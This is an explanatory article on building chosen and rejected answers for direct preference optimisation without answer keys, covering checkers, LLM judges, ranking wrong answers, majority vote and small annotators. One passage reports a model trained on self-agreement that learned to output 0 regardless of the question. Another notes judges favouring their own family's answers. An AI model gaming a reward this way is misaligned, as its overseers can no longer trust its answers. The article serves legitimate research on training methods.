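# Building chosen and rejected answers for direct preference optimisation when correct answers are scarce

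## How DPO learns from a pair of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better and the other worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it is now a routine stage in turning a raw model into a usable one. The pairs are easy to make when a program can check which answers are correct. No such check exists for much of what people want from language models, so the marks have to come from another source.

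Pretraining on a very large body of writing teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of one). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, explains that a model with only this training may answer a quiz question with another quiz question, because that is what usually comes next in its training data. The usual first correction is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. SFT only teaches the model to imitate, so it needs a good answer for every prompt and cannot mark an answer as one to avoid.

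A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one. Before DPO, developers first trained a separate reward model on such comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring answers, sampling new answers throughout. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss on the stored pairs.

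The loss uses two copies of the language model. Training changes one copy, called the policy. The other, called the reference model, is a frozen copy from before training, normally the SFT model, and DPO measures every change in the policy against it.

### The loss and its gradient

Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty, scaled by a number β, for diverging from the reference model. In the known solution to this problem, the best policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this formula for the reward. It equals β times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of the answer, plus a term that comes from the rescaling.

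That extra term is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. It drops out when two answers share a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, puts the chance that people prefer one answer to another at σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The rescaling term is the same for both answers, so subtraction removes it. What remains is the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio, and the loss for one pair is

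$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen answer, y_r the rejected answer, π_θ the policy and π_ref the reference model. The expression inside σ is the margin, which is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs by widening the margins.

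When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2, or about 0.693. Suppose that after some training the chosen answer's log-ratio is +3 and the rejected answer's is −2. The policy then gives the chosen answer about 20 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and the rejected answer about a seventh. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.2, the margin is 0.5, and the loss has fallen to about 0.474.

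The gradient describes how each pair moves the policy:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, w\,(g_c - g_r), \qquad w = \sigma\left(\hat r(y_r) - \hat r(y_c)\right)$$

Here g_c and g_r are the gradients of the policy's log-probability for the chosen and the rejected answer, and r̂ is the implicit reward. The term in brackets pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The weight w starts at 0.5, falls to about 0.38 in the example, and rises above 0.5 for any pair that the policy ranks the wrong way round, so the pairs it has not yet learned get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version without the weight and found that the model could degenerate.

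β has a further effect that is easy to get backwards. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, because a small shift in probability already yields a wide margin and the weight then fades. To reach a margin of 0.5, the two log-ratios must differ by 5 when β is 0.1 but only by 1 when β is 0.5. Values of β from different projects are not always comparable, though. The standard log-ratio is a sum over all the tokens of an answer, and some developers take the average per token instead, so that length counts for less. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, a report on a small mathematics model, do this and set β to 5.

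### What the label leaves out

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two implicit rewards, not on their absolute values, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one give the same margin as +3 and −2, and the same loss of 0.474, although in the first case the chosen answer has lost almost two thirds of its probability. Researchers call such a fall likelihood displacement.

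The training data has the same gap, because a preference label records which answer is better but not whether either is good. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ only by an amount set by the prompt, they predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. Subtracting a hundred points from the reward of every answer to a problem would therefore make no difference to DPO. A pair with an excellent proof and a decent one can have the same label, and the same starting loss, as a pair with a hopeless attempt and a slightly better one. This helps when correct answers are scarce, since a wrong answer can serve as the chosen one, but it is also a risk, because the gradient pushes the model towards that wrong answer just as it would towards a correct one.

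The label also doesn't record how much better the chosen answer is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if many people compared the same two answers, a larger gap in quality would mean a larger share of them chose the better one, but a dataset typically contains each pair only once, with one verdict.

Pairs with identical labels can affect a model quite differently. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked the order in which models learned to rank held-out pairs correctly, and found it much the same across runs and across models of different sizes and makers. Dropping the hardest pairs raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instruction following, by 9 to 16% over ordinary DPO. Mislabelling was apparently not the main cause, since flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not undo the harm. This is decent evidence that a correctly labelled pair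 can still be bad to train on. Larger models coped with more of the hard pairs, and the best share of the data to keep was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion.

### Two standard recipes

Developers can build pairs of correct and incorrect answers when they have a checker, a program that compares an answer's final result with a known answer or runs a set of tests. They sample several answers to a problem, run the checker on each, and pair one that passes, as the chosen answer, with one that fails, as the rejected answer. The same kind of checker often provides the reward in reinforcement learning. For example, *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) uses one that extracts the final answer to a maths problem and returns yes or no.

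Checkers are easy to run and mostly reliable, but a final answer can be right by luck, and answer keys contain mistakes. When Prignano and colleagues assembled worked solutions for an earlier training stage, they first discarded every solution whose answer didn't match the key. They then had a judge model reread the discarded solutions without the key, which recovered 18% of the discarded tokens. Pairing a correct chosen answer with an incorrect rejected one also requires the model to produce at least one of each on the same problem, unless another source supplies the missing answer.

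Without a checker, the common substitute is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare answers. Developers sample several answers to each prompt, then use the judge's best as the chosen answer and its worst as the rejected one. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (October 2026) describe this recipe in full in *LLM-jp-4*, a report on two Japanese models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. For each prompt, they sampled four answers from the SFT model they were about to train. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness or, on prompts about safety, from 1 to 5 for safety.

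Liu and colleagues kept a helpfulness pair only if its better answer scored above 6 and the two scores differed by at least 2 points. For safety pairs, the better answer had to score above 3 and the gap had to be at least 1. They also dropped pairs in which one final answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other, so that the model would not simply learn to prefer a certain length. This left about 155,000 pairs for the smaller model and 144,000 for the larger. They trained each model for two passes over its pairs, with β = 0.5.

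These limits partly make up for the fact that the loss ignores the judge's scores. The minimum score removes pairs whose better answer is poor, and the minimum gap removes pairs with nearly equal scores (margin filtering). But among the pairs that remain, a 10 over a 2 counts exactly as much as a 7 over a 5. The number of pairs can also fall sharply. From one set of maths prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model yielded 5,000 pairs with low reasoning effort and only 874 with high effort, perhaps because four long attempts at the same problem tend to score alike, or because more of them ran past the length limit.

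All of this depends on the judge picking the better answer. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) reports running a judge twice on each of 382 pairs and using only the 307 on which the two verdicts agreed for training or testing. Judges may also favour answers from models like themselves. To guard against this, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) never let a judge rank answers from its own model family, as they describe in *Thomson*, a report on models that Thomson Reuters built for professional work. Agreement between two passes shows that a judge is consistent, but it could still be consistently wrong, which is the more serious worry on hard reasoning problems.

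Answers sampled from the model being trained are on-policy, and answers from anywhere else, such as a stronger model or a human writer, are off-policy. DPO can use both. In the LLM-jp-4 recipe, both answers in a pair are on-policy, at least when training starts. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that standard DPO uses a fixed dataset. The answers therefore become less representative of the model's own output as the model changes. Online variants generate new pairs during training.

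In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe training a small chat model to refuse unsafe requests. They first used off-policy text, refusals written by people, as the chosen answers. These refusals had very low probability under the model, and training towards them made it refuse too often and lose other skills. Training on refusals that the model itself had written, under a suitable instruction, taught the behaviour without those side effects. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the result may not carry over to long chains of reasoning.

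### When there is no answer key

Many current pipelines run DPO after SFT and before reinforcement learning with a checker. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives this order for two openly documented model families, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Prignano and colleagues begin with distillation, in which the small model imitates a larger one's token probabilities, then run only 140 DPO updates before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues skip a separate SFT stage, because in their setting it quickly reduced general ability, and use DPO as a less resource-intensive way to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. LLM-jp-4's training ends with DPO and includes no reinforcement learning.

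The effect of the DPO stage depends heavily on the pairs. In Li and colleagues' tests, it improved writing and open-ended answers but barely changed knowledge and reasoning. But Chen and colleagues' first DPO stage improved reasoning by about 5% and worsened writing by about 3%.

Reliable marks are scarce for some tasks because they have no answer key. Li and colleagues observe that a piece of open-ended writing rarely has one best version. For other tasks, only specialists can tell better answers from worse ones, and specialists are expensive. To train and test models that write research reports, Chen and colleagues had experts write each question together with a list of what a competent answer must contain.

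The remaining case is a problem that the model never solves. An answer key may well exist, but every sampled attempt fails, so none can serve as the chosen answer. Reinforcement learning often stalls on such problems too. The common group-based methods score each attempt against its group's average, so when all attempts fail, each one is exactly average. Prignano and colleagues discard such groups because the model learns nothing from them.

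Several ways of building pairs rely on some other signal. Ranking wrong answers relies on a judgement of which one is closer to being right. Pairing a weak model with a weaker one relies on the known difference in ability between them. In the pairs that Prignano and colleagues used, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Targeted revision starts from a specific fault that a reader or a judge has found. In *StageWell* (2026), a Chinese collection of support dialogues, the faulty reply is the rejected answer and the repaired reply is the chosen one. Damaging a good answer needs no judge to find the error, because the developer introduced it. Branching at a faulty step compares two continuations of the same partial solution from the point where the reasoning goes wrong.

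## Judging which of two wrong answers is less wrong

When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, a developer can still build a preference pair by choosing whichever of two answers is closer to being right. Such pairs are plentiful, since ten wrong answers to one question make 45 of them. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can make that choice without seeing the answer key. They took questions from four tasks and sampled ten answers to each question from each of three models, Llama3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They then discarded the correct answers and had the same three models rank the rest, two at a time.

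This setup only simulates a shortage of correct answers. Yao and colleagues used the answer key to remove the correct answers and to grade the rankings. A developer with no key can't remove the correct answers, so a real dataset would also contain some pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, with the correct one rejected where the judge makes a mistake.

### Measuring wrongness

Grading the rankings requires a number for how wrong each answer is. Yao and colleagues picked a separate measure for each task, running from 0 to 1, where a higher score means closer to right:

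- Knowledge Crosswords is a multiple-choice quiz in which each option fills three blanks with names that must fit a list of facts. The score is the share of the three blanks that are correct.
- In the biography task, the model writes the life of a named person. The score is the share of its individual claims that passages from Wikipedia support, a measure called FActScore.
- COM² is a multiple-choice test of commonsense reasoning. The score comes from Vera, a model that rates how plausible a statement is.
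- NLGraph asks for the shortest path between two points (nodes) in a network whose links have weights. The score depends on how much heavier the answer's path is than the best one.

The formula for the path task is

$$p(y) = 1 - \frac{|w_y - w_{\text{best}}|}{w_{\text{worst}} - w_{\text{best}}}$$

where w_y is the weight of the path in answer y, w_best is the weight of the shortest path, and w_worst is the weight of the longest path that visits no node twice.

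One network in the paper has six nodes, numbered 0 to 5, and these links (weights in brackets): 0–1 (3), 0–2 (2), 0–3 (1), 0–5 (4), 1–2 (4), 1–4 (4), 1–5 (1), 2–3 (1), 2–4 (3), 3–4 (3), 3–5 (2) and 4–5 (2). The task is to find the shortest path from node 0 to node 4. (The printed question gives node 1 as the destination, but this is a slip, as the printed answers all end at node 4.) The shortest path is 0→3→4, which weighs 1 + 3 = 4. One wrong answer, 0→3→2→4, weighs 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, and another, 0→2→3→4, weighs 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. The longest path without a repeated node is 0→5→3→2→1→4, which weighs 4 + 2 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 15. On a scale from 1 for the shortest path to 0 for the longest, the two wrong answers score 1 − 1/11 ≈ 0.91 and 1 − 2/11 ≈ 0.82. In a wrong-over-wrong pair, the path of weight 5 should therefore be the chosen answer.

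These measures are rough. The path score ignores the reasoning, so a muddled argument that happens to end in a low-weight path scores better than a careful one with a mistake near the end. Vera's plausibility ratings are only a model's estimates. None of the measures could label the pairs in practice, because each depends on the right answer, reference documents or a model trained on correct answers.

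### Five ranking rules

The crudest rule Yao and colleagues tried was to pick the longer of two answers, on the assumption that more written-out reasoning brings an answer closer to being correct.

Answer frequency uses repetition among the samples. If a model gives m answers to a question, the frequency of answer y_i is

$$\text{freq}(y_i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[y_i = y_j]$$

and the rule prefers the more frequent of the two. It assumes that a model returns more often to its better answers. The rule can't rank biographies, since no two are the same.

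The token probability rule uses the model's own confidence in each answer. It computes the answer's negative log-likelihood, −Σ log p_t over its tokens t, and prefers the answer with the lower value. This works if the model is well calibrated, that is, if it gives higher probability to answers that are more likely to be right. It also requires access to the probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for text that its models had not written. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o could therefore rank only their own answers this way.

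Pairwise judging shows an LLM judge both answers and asks which it prefers on correctness. Judges often favour an answer for its position, so Yao and colleagues asked twice, with the order swapped. Let J(y₁, y₂) be 1 if the judge picks the answer shown first and −1 if it picks the second. The combined verdict is

$$f(y_1, y_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(y_1, y_2) - J(y_2, y_1)\right]$$

The judge compares y₁ and y₂ twice, with their order swapped the second time. The score is 1 if the judge picks y₁ both times, −1 if it picks y₂ both times, and 0 if its verdicts differ, in which case the pair is dropped. This rule assumes that a verdict that stays the same after the swap reflects the content of the answers.

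In the scoring rule, the judge reads several answers in one prompt and gives each a whole number from 0 to 5 for correctness. With Δ as the first answer's score minus the second's, the verdict is

$$f(y_1, y_2) = \text{sgn}(\Delta)\cdot \mathbb{1}\left[|\Delta| > M\right]$$

Yao and colleagues set the cutoff M to keep either the 50% or the 10% of pairs with the widest score gaps, on the assumption that a wide gap more reliably indicates a real difference. They put five answers in each scoring prompt, after a trial in which GPT-4o scored Llama3-8B's answers to the crossword and path questions. For the 10% of pairs with the widest gaps, accuracy was 0.723 when GPT-4o scored five answers at a time and 0.710 when it scored one at a time, so scoring answers together helped only slightly.

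### How often the rankings were right

Accuracy here is the share of pairs on which a rule agrees with the measure of wrongness, combined over the four tasks and the three models that wrote the answers. Random guessing would get 0.5. Ties count as errors, so some of the figures for all pairs are far below 0.5.

| Rule | All pairs | Widest 50% of gaps | Widest 10% of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.489 | 0.488 | 0.474 |
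| Answer frequency | 0.328 | 0.559 | 0.566 |
| Token probability (Llama3-8B) | 0.519 | 0.532 | 0.582 |
| Scores from Llama3-8B | 0.400 | 0.546 | 0.558 |
| Scores from GPT-3.5 | 0.335 | 0.547 | 0.590 |
| Scores from GPT-4o | 0.393 | 0.641 | 0.709 |

GPT-4o's scores with the strictest filter were best at identifying the less wrong answer. GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts reached 0.562 without the order check and 0.624 with it. Choosing the longer answer did worse than guessing, and did worst where the two lengths differed most, so longer wrong answers were, if anything, slightly further from correct than shorter ones.

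The order check removed many pairs. GPT-4o gave the same verdict in both orders on 60% of pairs, Llama3-8B on 29% and GPT-3.5 on 13%. Random verdicts would match on half the pairs, so the two weaker judges must have chosen largely by position. Pairwise judging also takes 90 calls to the judge to check all 45 pairs from ten answers in both orders, while scoring the ten answers takes two.

Commonsense was the hardest task, with an average accuracy of 0.522 across all methods, against 0.540 for paths, 0.560 for biographies and 0.578 for crosswords. But its measure of correctness is also the least reliable of the four, and some of the disagreement may be due to errors by Vera.

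GPT-4o was much worse at judging its own answers. With the strictest filter, its scores averaged about 0.71 over the tasks when the other two models had written the answers, and 0.52 when it had written them itself. The second figure is less reliable, because GPT-4o got few crosswords wrong and its result there seems to rest on about ten pairs. Without the crosswords, the averages over the other three tasks are 0.67 and 0.56. Subtler mistakes that are harder for any model to rank can't fully explain this gap, because Gemini Flash, a cheaper model from Google, averaged 0.66 on GPT-4o's answers to the same three tasks. This is a further reason, besides favouritism, not to let a model judge its own answers.

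A more serious worry is that judges may be unreliable on problems they can't solve, which are the problems for which developers would want wrong-over-wrong pairs. Yao and colleagues also tried chess puzzles and a harder set of graph problems. The judges' own accuracy was 46% on the chess puzzles, with four moves to choose from, and 20% on the graph problems. Even with the strictest filter, GPT-4o's scores fell from 0.709 to 0.541 on these harder tasks. Order-checked verdicts from GPT-3.5 did best, at 0.642, but its verdicts contradicted each other so often that few pairs were left to use.

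These judges date from 2024, and current models would surely rank most of these answers better, but later work has found the same weaknesses in other judges. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) finds that even on questions a judge answers correctly, it evaluates another model's wrong answers less accurately than that model's right ones. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) studies judges that compare search results for relevance. Between 24% and just over 45% of their verdicts flipped when the order of the results changed, and on about three quarters of the flipped pairs, the judge's confidence was above 0.95 both times. A developer therefore can't rely on the judge's stated confidence instead of swapping the order.

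### What margin filtering throws away

The accuracy figures make the strict filter look better than it is because they don't show how many pairs remain. Suppose GPT-4o scores 100 pairs. With no filter, it ranks about 39 correctly. Keeping only the 50 pairs with the widest score gaps leaves about 32 correct rankings, and keeping only the widest ten leaves about seven.

The first cut removes about 43 failures and only seven correct rankings. Many of the failures are ties, which could not have become preference pairs anyway. The second cut raises accuracy from 0.641 to 0.709 but discards 40 pairs, about 25 of them correct. By the same count, order-checked pairwise judging keeps 60 pairs, about 37 of them correct, so it yields more usable pairs than scoring with the 50% filter, at almost the same accuracy.

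The pairs left after filtering are also the easy ones to rank. Yao and colleagues broke down the crossword results by the number of correct blanks in each answer. With the strictest filter, GPT-4o's scores ranked an answer with two correct blanks above one with none 83% of the time, but ranked an answer with one correct blank above one with none only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. So when both answers are mostly wrong, even a wide gap between their scores is weak evidence that one is better, and the judge is most useful when at least one answer is close to correct.

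Gao and colleagues got better results by dropping the hardest pairs, which suggests that keeping easy pairs is not necessarily bad for training. The number of pairs also matters, and the clearest measurement of the trade-off between selecting pairs and keeping more of them comes from a different kind of label.

### Majority vote

Answer frequency was a poor guide among wrong answers, but it works much better when some of the samples are right. The usual argument is that correct solutions all end in the same answer, while incorrect ones end in many different answers. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* to build preference pairs without an answer key. They sampled eight solutions to each maths problem and counted how often each final answer appeared. They used a solution with the most common answer as the chosen one and a solution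 with the least common answer as the rejected one. They kept a problem only if at least half of its solutions gave the most common answer.

They also weighted the loss for each pair by its vote margin,

$$w = \frac{V(y_c) - V(y_r)}{k}$$

where V counts votes and k is the number of samples. If six of eight solutions agree and the rejected answer appears once, the weight is 5/8. The loss included an extra term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer. After one round of training, they sampled new solutions from the improved model and repeated the process. They also had a model write extra problems, which need no answers.

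After two rounds, Llama-3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 41.2% to 63.9%. Training on pairs of right and wrong answers, identified with the answer key, raised it to 64.3%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 14.5% to 19.7%, compared with 20.3% when using the key. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it rose from 11.6% to 18.1%, but the model had trained on the test puzzles, without their solutions.

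The vote also beat a reward model that scored the solutions. Training on pairs built from the reward model's highest- and lowest-scored solutions gave 50.1% accuracy on GSM8K and 18.1% on MATH, even though the reward model had learned from both datasets. On ZebraLogic, it slightly lowered accuracy. The reward model ranked a wrong answer above a right one more often than the vote did, while the vote produced more ties, which get a weight of zero.

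Prasad and colleagues varied the vote threshold on MATH and used the answer key to check the resulting pairs:

| Votes needed | Chosen minus rejected accuracy | Number of pairs | Test accuracy after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 points | 6,700 | 15.4% |
| 30% | 44 points | 2,400 | 16.3% |
| 50% | 57 points | 1,800 | 17.4% |
| 70% | 68 points | 700 | 14.8% |

Label accuracy kept improving as the threshold rose, but test accuracy peaked at 50% and then fell almost to the untrained model's 14.5%. With only 700 pairs, cleaner labels did not make up for the lost data. The best threshold could well be different for another task, but this result is a reason not to choose a filter by label accuracy alone.

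Voting cannot help on a problem that the model never solves, because even if mistakes are scattered, the most common one need not be the mildest. That probably explains why frequency reached only 0.566 in Yao and colleagues' tests. On problems that the model solves occasionally, voting can do harm, because a common mistake becomes the chosen answer and the rare correct solution may become the rejected one.

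Later studies suggest that this is common on hard problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes that answer more likely to win the vote. It also tests two warning signs that take little compute, agreement among a few samples and uncertainty in the token probabilities, and neither identified the problems on which voting hurts accuracy. A high vote threshold is therefore only a partial safeguard.

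Repeated training on votes can produce worse failures. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own samples. By step 846, it worked out the correct result on science problems but then gave 0 as the final answer, whatever the question. All the samples agreed, so each earned the full reward. Prasad and colleagues' method is less prone to this because it rebuilds the pairs only once, but their models' answers still became more uniform with each round.

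Researchers still disagree about when voting is good enough. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), stresses that agreement does not independently guarantee correctness, and that training on it can improve a model at first and then make it collapse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of why training on votes can track training on verified answers. It examines whether the label errors across a whole batch have a component in common. If they don't, many individual labels could be wrong without pushing the model in any consistent direction, but a shared misconception could push it in one.

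*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) reports that rules combining answer frequency with a judge's ranking beat majority voting alone on the same sets of answers. Where correct answers were present but outnumbered, the judge's top choice was better than the vote on 54.5% of questions and worse on 24.5%. The experiments tested ways to pick a final answer and did not involve training, but the same combination could pick the chosen answer in a preference pair.

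### The confidence of a small annotator

A third source of labels is a small model trained to predict human preferences. The model only scores answers, unlike methods that use a small model's own answers as the rejected ones. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used annotators with 125 million and 500 million parameters. They replaced each annotator's last layer with one that outputs a single score, and trained it on the 30% of a preference dataset whose human labels they kept. The annotator then scored both answers in each remaining pair, and the higher-scoring one became the chosen answer.

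Afzali and colleagues multiplied the DPO loss for each pair by the annotator's confidence,

$$C = 2\sigma(s_c - s_r) - 1$$

where s_c and s_r are the scores of the chosen and the rejected answer. A gap of 0.1 gives a weight of about 0.05, a gap of 1 gives 0.46, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. Doubtful pairs stay in the dataset but hardly affect the model.

A separate reward model scored the trained model's answers against those of the same model after SFT only. The trained model won a comparison if its answer scored higher. Averaged over datasets of assistant replies and summaries, Qwen2.5-7B won 70.6% of comparisons when trained with the weighted labels and 65.1% with human labels on all the data. For OPT-1.3B, an older model, the figures were 68.8% and 66.4%. Weighting also beat filtering, averaging 72.3% over six combinations of model and dataset, compared with 68.5% for keeping the most confident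 30% of pairs and 67.5% for keeping the top 40%. The best cutoff differed between datasets, so a developer would not know in advance which one to use.

It is surprising that these labels should beat human ones, because the annotators agreed with the human labels only 63 to 69% of the time. Human verdicts on such replies are noisy, and the weights may pick out the clear cases. The comparison is also flawed because each model first went through SFT on the answers its own label source had marked as chosen, so models trained on human labels and those trained on the annotator's labels had different starting points to beat. Afzali and colleagues also ran each setting once and used a reward model for all the scoring, so the advantage over human labels is uncertain.

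The advantage of weighting over filtering is easier to believe because Prasad and colleagues found something similar with votes. On the same pairs, their weights raised GSM8K accuracy from 58.5% to 61.0% after the first round. Yao and colleagues used their judge's scores only to filter pairs, but the score gap could also serve as a weight, which would keep the many pairs that a 10% cutoff discards.

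The small annotator is cheap to run, but it must first be trained on human judgements, which in these experiments were of ordinary assistant replies and summaries. To use such an annotator on failed proofs, a developer would first have to pay specialists to rank some of them.

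## Training on wrong answers only

To test whether training on ranked wrong answers improves a model, Yao and colleagues ran DPO on Llama3-8B with pairs in which both answers were wrong. The trained model gave more correct answers, and its remaining mistakes were less serious. But the gains varied widely across tasks, and some were too small to distinguish from chance.

Each run used 4,000 pairs. To save memory, Yao and colleagues used low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. They compared four sources of labels. Three came from GPT-4o: its order-checked pairwise verdicts, its scores for the 50% of pairs with the widest score gaps, and its scores for the 10% with the widest gaps. The fourth, called the oracle, was each task's own measure of wrongness. They tried each source on Llama3-8B's own answers and on a pool of answers from Llama3-8B,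 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which gives eight results per task.

They measured three outcomes on held-out questions:

- The score of the remaining errors is the average correctness score, from 0 to 1, of the answers that are still wrong. It can understate an improvement, because a nearly correct answer that becomes correct drops out of the average.
- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. A biography counted as correct if more than 90% of its claims had support.
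- Calibration error compares the model's confidence with how often it is right.

To compute the calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, N is the total number of answers, and acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and average confidence in band b. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

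### Gains by task

On average across all tasks and runs, the score of the remaining errors rose by 0.074, accuracy rose by 0.045 and calibration error fell by 0.044. Each cell in the table shows the figure for the untrained model, followed by the average of the eight results.

| Task | Score of remaining errors | Accuracy | Best accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.750 → 0.829 | 0.142 → 0.225 | 0.303 | 0.649 → 0.542 |
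| Biographies | 0.532 → 0.667 | 0.027 → 0.080 | 0.129 | 0.576 → 0.521 |
| Crosswords | 0.466 → 0.523 | 0.555 → 0.587 | 0.627 | 0.235 → 0.222 |
| Commonsense | 0.312 → 0.337 | 0.669 → 0.683 | 0.698 | 0.053 → 0.052 |

Yao and colleagues suggest that the model improved most on paths and biographies because these tasks are open-ended, while a multiple-choice question has only a few possible wrong answers. The model also started out worst on these two tasks, so it had more room to improve. The biography result has a further weakness, because a model can raise its score by making fewer and safer claims without knowing any more about the person.

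In the network described earlier, training on a pair of wrong answers could lead the model to a right one. The chosen path is 0→3→2→4 and the rejected path is 0→2→3→4. Training on this pair favours taking the short link from node 0 to node 3. If the model then goes straight from node 3 to node 4, as it did in the rejected answer, it finds the shortest path, 0→3→4. Likelihood displacement could also help if both wrong answers lose probability and some of it goes to the correct one.

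The improvement did not carry over reliably to related tasks. Yao and colleagues tested models trained on commonsense questions on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. They tested models trained on shortest paths on maximum-flow problems, where the model works out how much can pass through a network from one point to another. Over the six runs with GPT-4o's labels, average accuracy fell from 0.737 to 0.722 on HellaSwag and rose from 0.069 to 0.087 on the flow problems. Wrong answers to the flow problems moved much closer to the right number, raising their score from 0.112 to about 0.34. Oddly, oracle labels raised that score only to 0.151 and 0.202.

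Yao and colleagues also trained models on two question sets for which they had no measure of how wrong an answer was, SciBench (college science problems) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions). Of the eight runs that used GPT-4o's scores as labels, seven lowered the model's accuracy and one raised it by 0.003. They conclude that the method needs tasks on which some wrong answers are clearly better than others. The result is discouraging for developers with no answer key, who are more likely to use wrong-over-wrong pairs for hard science questions than for shortest-path problems.

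Wrong-over-wrong pairs may also be harder to use with other losses. On the path task, Yao and colleagues tried four alternatives to DPO on six sets of pairs. SimPO, which uses no reference model, made the model collapse on all six sets, and IPO did so on four. The other two losses left the model worse than before training. Yao and colleagues had searched for good settings for DPO but apparently not for the alternatives, so the comparison is weak evidence about which loss is best.

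### How much could be chance

The test sets were small. Yao and colleagues split 625 questions on each of three tasks, and 380 path problems, into training, validation and test sets in a ratio of about 8:1:1, which left about 62 test questions per task and only 38 for paths. They appear to have sampled ten answers to each path test problem, since the scores of 0.142 and 0.303 match 54 and 115 out of 380 answers. Repeated answers reduce the uncertainty in these scores less than new questions would, because a model tends to get the same problems right or wrong each time.

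If each question counts only once, the standard error of a single accuracy figure is about 6 percentage points on the crosswords, the commonsense questions and the path problems. Repeated answers reduce it, but probably not enough to make the average gains of 3 points on crosswords and 1 point on commonsense convincing. The largest gain on paths, 16 points, is much harder to attribute to chance. All eight path results improved by at least 4 points, but they share one set of test questions and one baseline, so they are not independent.

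Yao and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so their results don't show how much scores vary from one seed to another. They searched over the learning rate, its schedule, the weight decay (which keeps the weights small) and the number of passes over the data, with three options for each, or 81 combinations. They picked the settings on a validation set about as small as the test set, so a difference of a few points between two runs could easily come from which settings happened to score best on it.

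### Compared with correct answers

Yao and colleagues also trained on right-over-wrong pairs and on half-and-half mixtures of the two kinds. They left out the biographies, which have no single right answer. The table gives accuracy after training.

| Training pairs | Crosswords | Commonsense | Shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.555 | 0.669 | 0.142 |
| Wrong-over-wrong, best of eight | 0.627 | 0.698 | 0.303 |
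| Half and half, best of eight | 0.785 | 0.748 | 0.308 |
| Right-over-wrong, model's own answers | 0.805 | 0.692 | 0.153 |
| Right-over-wrong, three models' answers | 0.787 | 0.711 | 0.268 |

The two "best of eight" rows have an advantage because the highest of eight noisy results is usually a lucky one. Even so, right-over-wrong pairs led by 18 points on the crosswords. Replacing some of them with wrong-over-wrong pairs lowered results there. With GPT-4o's labels, the half-and-half mixtures reached only 0.665 to 0.711.

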